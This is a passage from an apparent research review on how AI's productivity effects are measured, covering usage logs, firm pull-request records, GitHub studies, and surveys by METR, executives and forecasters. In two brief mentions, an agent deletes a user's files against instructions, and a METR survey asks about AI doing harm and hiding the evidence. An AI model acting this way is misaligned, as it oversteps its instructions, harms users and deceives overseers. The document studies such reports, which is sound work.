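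Users who give up can also distort what the logs show. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 succeed, 15 fail and the user complains, and 25 fail and the user leaves without comment. A judge that treats silence as success will record a success rate of 85% instead of 60%. The logs also miss the time people spend finishing a job by hand after giving up, which makes the time saving look larger. But early exits can also make a model look less capable than it is, since one more attempt might have worked. Anthropic's API records have a related problem, because each covers a single request and reply that may come from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude classified 49% of them as successful, compared with 67% of chatbot conversations.

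Providers probably tend to publish results that make their products look useful. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, for instance, the two academics who weren't employed by OpenAI worked on the paper as paid OpenAI contractors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure in it comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can download summaries of the data, but they can't relabel the conversations to check the results.

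Even accurate figures can give a flattering impression. OpenAI reports that since February the number of weekly Codex users in business accounts has grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering. If only a handful of lawyers used Codex in February, the 108-fold rise may have added far fewer users than the fivefold rise among engineers.

Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who have delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives the latest figure as 25.6%. But this share could rise a lot without the typical request getting any longer, because people who make more requests are more likely to make at least one long one. If 1% of all requests are that long, someone who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of including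 one, and someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance. The share is also based on what users requested, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks Codex completed.

This bias has limits, since providers publish some unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, chose to report the 49% success rate and to cut its productivity estimate almost in half. But nobody outside the companies knows what they have left out, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the size of the bias.

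### What a single success can prove

As with benchmarks, one verified success in real use is enough to show that a capability exists, even if somebody carefully picked the example.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com. The attack is real even though Anthropic had good reason to publicise it and may have tried many other problems without success.

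A model and a researcher achieved this success together, so it doesn't by itself prove that the model could have done the same unaided. A full transcript would help settle that, because it would show who had which idea.

One success also can't show how often the model would succeed. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Breaking a scheme like HAWK would cost that much if every such attempt worked, but an average of $1 million if one in ten worked and each attempt cost the same. To find the success rate, researchers would need a record of all the attempts, including the failures.

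Other cryptographers could check the HAWK attack. Most of the successes in a usage index have been assessed only by a model, and the privacy rules would remove anything that only one person had done. The best evidence of what AI can do at its limits is therefore likely to come from individual cases published in full.

A transcript of an agent deleting a user's files against instructions is enough to establish that this can happen. METR notes that transcripts can reveal kinds of failure that curated benchmarks miss. A developer who finds a harmful failure has good reason to fix it before anyone knows how common it is.

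## Output records from firms and code repositories

Many companies have records of finished work, such as customer problems solved or pull requests merged, that go back to before anyone there used AI. Researchers can use these records to look for AI's effect without asking anyone to stop using it. But because access to AI wasn't assigned at random, researchers need another way to estimate what output would have been without it.

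One option is to compare people's output before and after they got AI. This goes wrong if their output would have changed anyway, for example because they were gaining experience. Another is to compare AI users with non-users, which goes wrong if the better workers got AI first. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons:

effect = change in output among AI users − change in output among non-users

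*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) reports that customer-support agents solved an average of 2.0 problems an hour before they got an AI assistant and 2.5 afterwards. Agents who never got it averaged 1.7. Suppose those agents averaged 1.6 in the early months and 1.8 in the later ones.

| Problems solved per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who got AI | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
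| Agents who didn't | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

A before-and-after comparison would give a gain of 25%, and comparing the two groups at the end would give 39%. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%.

The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels, but one can't already be improving faster than the other. If many of the agents who got AI were new and still learning quickly, they might have reached 2.3 without it. The true gain would then be 0.2, and the method would overstate it by half.

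Researchers usually check whether the groups' output was already diverging before AI arrived. This check can reveal an earlier trend, but not another change that begins in the same month as AI use. For example, a developer might install an AI tool because a big project is starting, and the project alone would raise their output.

Employers often introduce AI in stages, in a staggered rollout. Researchers can then compare someone who gets AI in March with a colleague who won't get it until June. Comparing a new user with someone who already has AI is riskier. Suppose the new user's output rises from 10 to 12, while the early adopter's rises from 12 to 15 because AI helps more with practice. Subtracting the early adopter's gain from the new user's gives 2 − 3 = −1, so AI appears to do harm even though it helped both people.

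### Customer support

The agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study worked for a large software company that introduced its assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant.

Only two people ran the training sessions, so the date an agent got AI depended partly on the trainers' availability. But managers chose who attended, and the agents who got AI were already solving more problems than the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 23.9% when they adjusted only for month and location. The estimate fell to 15.2% when they also accounted for lasting differences between agents and for time in the job, so more than a third of the original figure came from differences between the agents.

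A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results. It provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial normally would, because the researchers didn't know which agents had been in the control group and had to compare the AI users with all other agents.

Less skilled agents solved about 30% more problems an hour. The most skilled got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI's effects varied more with skill. With AI, the lowest-ranked of five groups of agents responded about 12% faster, while the top group responded 9% more slowly and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

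Customer support suits this kind of study unusually well. The software company sent each chat to whichever agent was free, so agents couldn't switch to tasks that AI had made easy. Researchers can also count solved problems, which are close to what the company wants. Software developers have much more freedom to choose their tasks, and what researchers can count is often further from what customers pay for.

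### A firm that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

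Before they used AI, early adopters were already more productive than their coworkers by nearly two standard deviations. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change in output with that month's change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46x at April 2026 levels of use.

The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, so the method can't show whether AI caused it. For example, if the company's automated code reviewers sped everyone up, difference-in-differences would subtract that benefit. He and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the company's output was between about 1.5x and 2.09x.

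The lower figure is also uncertain. The study's preferred method gives an average gain of 22% over all the months after adoption. Two methods that never use earlier adopters as the comparison group give 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. By 2026, few non-users were left for comparison. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the AI tools' logs, 36 had still submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. METR's follow-up trial had a similar problem when developers became unwilling to work without AI.

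The target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but they are unlikely to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the extra work wasn't mostly routine maintenance. None of this measures the value of the added code. AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired mistakes in AI-written code.

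The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but people have to notice a fault before they reverse it, and they were reading less of the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

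The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They measured output at six stages, from lines of code through commits (saved sets of related changes) to releases (versions of software packaged for people to use).

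The study compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task alone. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
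| Lines of code | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The headline figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Lines of code rose 17-fold with the same tools.

To estimate what adopters would have done without AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each one with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI undetected. However, the estimated effect of AI then includes anything else that made coding activity grow faster in the later year.

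People may also adopt tools when they are about to do a lot of coding anyway. To address this, Demirer and colleagues compared adopters only with developers who were active on the matching date, then repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI. A GitHub subscription had no clear lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if all of that 23% is bias, it is far smaller than the 109% rise for interactive agents.

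The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so occasional coders count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The total amount of code therefore probably rose by much less than 180%.

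The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

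### AI-written code in public projects

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds a much smaller effect. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. If people had kept writing as many functions as before and AI had added its own, the number of functions would have risen by 41% (1/0.71). The 3.6% and 41% figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them suggests that AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much it increases output.

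Evidence about the quality of AI-written code is mixed. Hao He and colleagues found that open-source projects developed faster at first after adopting Cursor, but their code became more complex in the long run. Popescu and colleagues found that developers later rewrote more of the code written by agents than of the code written by people. But when Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The experiment is better evidence about cause, because in ordinary projects people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. However, it may miss problems that take years to appear in a large project.

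Data on code review have the same selection problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but under 30% of those from "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most. AI can't account for the whole 50-point gap, because people reviewed only about half of the same group's pull requests in early 2024, before agents were in use. That share has since fallen by at least 20 points, while the share for pull requests with no trace of AI has barely changed.

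### Why the effect shrinks

In these studies, the effect tends to be smaller when the measure is closer to finished products than to the writing of code. Anthropic's eightfold rise is in code per engineer, so the rise in finished products is probably much smaller.

AI's wordier code explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why pull requests rise more than releases. Targets don't explain it either, because the pattern appears across thousands of public projects, most of which presumably had no target.

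Demirer and colleagues favour bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review and design. If AI multiplies output at one stage by *G* and people do no extra work at the next, output there is multiplied by *G*′, where

1/*G*′³ = 0.75/*G*³ + 0.25

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, predicts 9.1% more releases, compared with the 10.2% they measured. Even with unlimited code, the formula would predict an increase of only 9.5%. Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, so if the formula is right, these agents must help with more than writing code.

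The close fit doesn't prove that human work is the bottleneck, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many steadily shrinking patterns. Better evidence comes from the firm that He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer doubled and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company still merged most of the extra work, partly by letting software do more of the reviewing.

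Delay probably matters too. The effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, and Demirer and colleagues followed developers for only 30 weeks. Release counts also don't reflect how much each release contains. A team that publishes monthly will record 12 releases a year even if it puts more into each one, so the 30% may understate how much more software people receive.

The most natural explanation for the apps that hardly anyone uses is that they have little value. But people have limited time for new apps, and app stores can recommend only so many. Total use could stay flat even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

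### Capability and adoption

Chan and colleagues separate tests of whether AI could automate research from measures of how far companies have automated it in practice. Output records mainly provide the latter. They can show that a company got more done with AI, but a small gain doesn't show that the AI was incapable of more.

At the firm in He and colleagues' study, developers had the same tools for old and new code. Adopting AI raised their output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The same AI can therefore appear to have a large or small effect depending on the project. Demirer and colleagues report no effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those products could not publish one. The companies had built the products that way, so the result is not evidence of whether the underlying models could prepare a release.

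Records could still reveal improvements in capability if people's output jumped whenever a better model came out. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the first people to adopt Claude Code rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. But He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after that release or two others. They had little chance of detecting one, since only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of the three. Their logs also don't record which model each developer used, and developers were already using AI more every month.

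## Surveys of users, managers and experts

Logs and output records show what people did with AI, but rarely why they did it or what they plan to do next, so researchers have to ask them. Surveys can cover people in every occupation, including those who never use AI and so don't appear in a provider's logs. They can also reach staff at companies that publish little about their work, as Anthropic's staff polls do.

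*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives about AI at their firms. Those who weren't investing in it mainly blamed immature technology, untrained staff and worries about privacy. Half of all the executives said AI would not replace any roles, and 6% were unsure. Plans like these don't show up in output data until firms act on them.

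Some of the work that AI creates also leaves little record. The Miami Herald describes a survey in which most employees said they spent over six hours a week on tasks such as correcting their chatbots' mistakes or gathering the files the AI needed. METR asked technical workers about times when an AI had done something harmful and tried to hide the evidence, though it has not yet analysed the answers.

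### METR's survey of technical workers

The 349 people in METR's survey included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR recruited participants through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each.

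With a response rate this low, a small difference in willingness to answer can change the result a lot. Suppose AI gives half of all developers an uplift of 1.2x and the other half 3x. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second respond, the response rate is 2%, and three-quarters of the answers come from the second group. The average in the survey would be 2.55x, when the true average is 2.1x. Nobody knows whether METR's sample is skewed this way, and people with unusually low opinions of AI may also be keen to answer.

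METR asked about speed once and about value in three ways, where value means whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value uplift, around March 2026, three wordings | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value uplift recalled for March 2025 | 1.3x |
| Value uplift expected for March 2027 | 2.5x |

One question about value was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". Another had respondents imagine a team replacing them with identical people who had no AI: "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

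METR designed the months and fraction questions to produce matching answers. Someone who said they would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one month, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people sharing a job have to coordinate, but it didn't clearly find this.

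METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it looked at. They know how much developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's help, so they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or corrected too far. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other respondents' answers are probably too high, but the survey can't rule out the alternatives.

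METR also examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was mostly a gain in speed or quantity. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

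This is good evidence that some of the most extreme answers are exaggerated. It is weaker evidence about the median, since seven people are only 2% of the sample and the median would barely change if METR removed them all.

As another check, METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would sacrifice to keep access to AI for a month, on the theory that people who get a lot of value from it should be willing to give something up. The median answer was 29%, or $2,900 for someone earning $10,000 a month.

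METR considers this weak evidence. Respondents didn't have to pay what they offered, and some offered more than their entire estimated salary. The salaries were themselves guesses by Claude Opus 4.6, based on each person's employer and location. The question also doesn't quite measure how much AI increases the value of someone's work, because most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer. A salaried engineer whose work doubles in value may have little financial reason to pay for AI, and another might pay a lot just to avoid tedious work.

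### Why the numbers are noisy

To answer a question about uplift, people have to imagine working without AI, decide which tasks the question covers, and average over those tasks. Careful people can disagree at each step.

A survey question about how much AI speeds up someone's work can have several correct answers. For example, someone might use AI for half of a 40-hour week, on work that it speeds up fivefold. They could answer 5x for the AI-assisted work alone, 3x for everything they did that week, or 1.67x for an ordinary week's work before AI, if half of those hours went to work that AI speeds up. Few people will stop to work out which answer the researchers want.

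Imagining work without AI also gets harder with time. A developer who last coded without it two years ago may have forgotten how long it took or become slower at it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 people imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them expected AI to bring it sooner. The result shows that they are optimistic, but it can't show that AI has sped up any research, because both the discovery and the ten-year estimate were hypothetical.

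Random errors matter less in a large sample, but an error that all respondents share doesn't shrink. If each person's answer is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the geometric mean of 349 answers will typically be off by only about 4%.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

METR found moderate correlations between respondents' answers to its different value questions, which suggests that they weren't typing random numbers. But this doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because someone who overestimates AI will probably do so on every question.

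A simple model shows how little the correlation proves. Suppose the logarithm of each answer is the sum of the person's true uplift (also as a logarithm), that person's lasting bias, and a random error that differs between questions. If the three are independent, the correlation between two answers is

correlation = (*U* + *B*) / (*U* + *B* + *E*)

where *U* is how much true uplift varies between people, *B* is how much their biases vary, and *E* is the size of the random errors, all measured as variances. If AI helped everyone equally, *U* would be zero. The correlation would still be 0.5 if *B* and *E* were equal, although the answers would then contain no information about who benefits more. An error that everyone shares has no effect on the correlation, so this check can't detect it.

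Survey respondents recalled a value uplift from AI of 1.3x for March 2025. METR notes that this fits what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their speed at the time, but its measurements in that trial showed a slowdown. The agreement between the two groups may only mean that both made the same mistake, though the comparison is imperfect because the survey covered more kinds of work and asked about value rather than speed.

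METR also checked answers for consistency to remove bad data. It gave people points for suspicious answers and excluded the ten out of 359 who scored more than five. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time, such as ranges whose minimums added up to at least 150% of the week.

Some of the other flags could catch honest people. Someone earned points for saying that AI had become less valuable to them since 2025, or for reporting a large gain in speed alongside a large loss of value. Both are possible. AI can make a person faster while drawing them into less useful work. A filter like this could tilt a sample towards people who tell the expected story, but METR excluded so few people that the effect on most results is probably small. (The median for speed is an exception, because it can change depending on how strict the filter is.)

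### Hours saved across the workforce

Technical workers are a small part of the labour force, so Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, use a survey designed to represent all working-age adults in the US. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. By their estimates, AI saved 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, if non-users are counted as saving no time.

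Nearly all of this growth seems to come from more people using AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that users saved 5.4% of their work hours in November 2024, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If those users worked average hours, an overall saving of 2.2% across all workers means users saved about 5.5% of their hours on average, almost the same as before.

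This is surprising, because the models improved so much between the surveys. Perhaps newer users get less out of AI than the early ones did. But the survey may also have missed some of the gains, because its highest answer option is "more than 4" additional hours. Someone who was three times as productive with AI across a 40-hour week would have needed 80 more hours without it, but would choose the same option as someone who had needed five.

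In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job and that about 70% of those had used it in the past week (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). That is about 38.5% of all workers, close to the 39.2% in the other survey. People can usually remember whether they used AI last week, which would explain why the two surveys agree more closely on this than surveys do on uplift.

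| Time saved in the past week | Share of that week's users |
|---|---|
| AI took extra time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The median time saved is between one and two hours, but the average depends heavily on how much the top group saved. The average across all users is about 1.9 hours if people in that group saved five hours each, and about 4.1 hours if they saved 20.

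These savings look small next to the 3x in METR's survey, partly because most people use AI for only a small part of their work. The FRED Blog reports that workers used AI in 6.3% of all working hours. If the whole 2.2% saving came from those hours, AI made people about 1.35 times as fast while they were using it.

People in computing and mathematical jobs reported larger time savings, but Bick and colleagues put them at only 2.6% to 3.8% of hours between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That group includes people who don't use AI, whereas METR's sample was full of enthusiasts who answered several months later, after agents had improved. The surveys also worded their questions differently, and "the same amount of work" may make people think of a fixed workload, while a question about speed can make them think of the extra things they now do with AI. The surveys are therefore compatible,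 but neither figure describes technical workers in general.

Results for single occupations can be very noisy. Among architects and engineers, Bick and colleagues report savings of 1.8%, 3.2%, 1.4%, 2.5% and 3.9% in five successive quarters. Most of the drop from 3.2% to 1.4% is probably chance, because AI is unlikely to have lost more than half its usefulness to engineers in the middle of 2025.

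### What executives report

Executives can see a firm's sales and staffing, which most of its employees can't. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In most of the countries a central bank ran the survey. The US and UK teams recruit by telephone, confirm who people are, and don't pay them. These practices help keep out impostors, who can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of people like senior executives, according to a study the paper cites.

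About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. The average reported effect was a gain of 0.29%. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

These averages are calculated from broad categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger gain as 7.5%. The 12% of executives who expected a large gain therefore contribute 0.9 percentage points (0.12 × 7.5), well over half of the 1.4% average. If their firms gained 10% each, the average would be about 1.7%.

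Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' past forecasts of sales and employment with the results a year later to show that the executives are well informed. The forecasts and results were clearly related, but the slope for sales in one comparison was only 0.49, so a firm that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points more than another's typically saw them grow about five points more. Executives also learn their actual sales, but they never learn how much of the change was due to AI. Accurate sales forecasts therefore only modestly support their estimates of AI's effect.

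Employees and executives gave different answers to the same questions. About 3,000 US workers expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9% and employment by 0.5% over three years. US executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. Executives may know more about planned job cuts, and employees about how well the tools work.

Baslandze and colleagues found a similar disagreement within single people's answers. They asked finance chiefs how AI had changed output per worker, and separately how it had changed revenue and employment. Productivity can be worked out from the second pair of answers:

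implied productivity growth ≈ revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For 2025 this gave 0.6%. The gains that executives reported directly were about three times as large, close to the 1.8% that their revenue and employment forecasts implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits are real but take time to show up in revenue. Executives may instead have overestimated the gains, and expected revenue to reflect a benefit that doesn't exist. Revenue data for 2026 should help to determine which explanation is right.

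Surveys disagree even about how many firms use AI. In late 2025 one US government survey found that 18% of businesses did, while Yotzov and colleagues put the US figure at 78%. Their figure gives more weight to firms with more employees, which use AI more, and they showed executives a list of AI technologies, from text generation to robotics. An executive who wouldn't describe the firm as an AI user might still tick "text generation" because the marketing team uses a chatbot.

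### Expert forecasts

Surveys are also the main source of evidence about what researchers expect. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It took place in October 2023, so its forecast dates are a poor guide to what researchers think now, but it remains one of the best demonstrations of how much the wording of questions affects the answers.

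Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because occupations consist largely of tasks.

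The questions differed in other ways too. Only the version about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference mattered most.

The survey also randomly varied the form of the question. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years until each was reached, while the other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. For the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Because the versions were assigned at random, the form of the question must have caused most of that gap.

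The response rate was 15%, much higher than METR's 2%, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias in who took part. But a representative sample doesn't help much if the answer depends this strongly on how the question is asked. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative than any single forecast date. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

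Comparing surveys with different wording is risky. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the gap between the two percentages doesn't show by how much, because the questions were different.

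The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panel does agree, the median date was 2050.

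*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises the wording of a 2025 question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, so people who expected less had no suitable option and may have raised their expectations to fit. One of the panel's researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that matched best, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

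The institute corrected its report after another criticism. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but the institute reported this as the probability of the scenario, which is a different quantity. An expert would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow".

Wording can have an enormous effect on people's estimates of how likely rare events are. In an earlier survey by the institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

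Near-term forecasts are easier to check, and most recent ones have underestimated progress. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had also found that benchmark scores were rising faster than most forecasters expected.

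Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But half of the forecasters in that group expected human-level AI by 2030, so their forecasts may have been accurate because they generally expect fast progress and progress in 2025 was fast.

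*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would normally make forecasts too early, but recent errors have mostly been forecasts that were too late. People seem to overestimate how much AI helps them now and underestimate how quickly it will improve, so no single correction works for every survey.

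### Ways to improve surveys

METR's main recommendation is to ask about value instead of speed, because value is closer to what a company or policymaker wants to know. This should make people less likely to count large time savings on work that hardly matters. But value is harder to think about, and METR's three wordings still gave quite different medians. People also still have to imagine their job without AI.

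METR would also like to hear from managers and people who study productivity inside companies. They see the work of many employees and help decide how much to spend on AI, so they may judge its value more realistically than the person using it. The executive surveys give some reason to doubt this, since finance chiefs' estimates of productivity didn't match their own figures for revenue and staff. A manager of a small team may estimate productivity better than a finance chief, but nobody seems to have checked such managers' estimates against measured output.

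Repeated panels would remove the need for people to recall their past uplift. When METR asks people in 2026 how much AI helped them in 2025, their answers may reflect how much better they think the models have become. If METR asks the same people again in March 2027, it can compare their answers with the 2.5x they predicted. A constant proportional bias also would not affect the measured growth rate. If everyone always overstates their uplift by half, a rise from 1.3x to 2x is still growth of 54%.

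Surveying the same people each time also means that a change in the results can't come from new people joining. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves of its survey. The experts' average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. This rise could still be misleading if the people who dropped out had changed their minds differently, and biases may shift as people get used to the tools.

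Time diaries, in which people write down what they do as they do it, would reduce errors of memory. They could record the hours spent checking and correcting AI output, which people may forget when they estimate time saved. But they wouldn't show how long the work would have taken without AI. People who run several agents at once would also find them hard to keep, a problem that made many of the time records in METR's follow-up trial unreliable.

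The most ambitious fix is to actually take AI away from some respondents. METR suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up, then removing their access for a month with some probability. Researchers commonly run such tests by drawing a price at random. If it is higher than the amount a person named, they pay the random price and remove access, and if it is lower, the person keeps AI and gets nothing. Telling the truth is the best strategy, because someone who would accept $2,000 but asks for $5,000 could miss a $3,000 payment.

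METR would also ask employers how much money they would accept to give up AI, since employers receive most of the benefit, and ask workers the same question about other tools. A large figure for AI would be less impressive if people wanted just as much money to give up their calendar software.

Paying people to give up AI would also show how much work they get done without it, but those who value it most would ask for more than the researchers could pay. The recruitment problems in METR's follow-up trial suggest that many people would do this. Choosing at random which participants lose access would give a fairer comparison, but participants would have to be willing to risk a month without AI.

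## Combining kinds of evidence on software and AI research

Surveys, trials and transcripts each give an estimate of how much AI speeds up technical work, and each estimate is probably wrong. Researchers can still learn from them by combining them, which is called triangulation and works best when the sources are wrong for different reasons.

### Different errors and opposite errors

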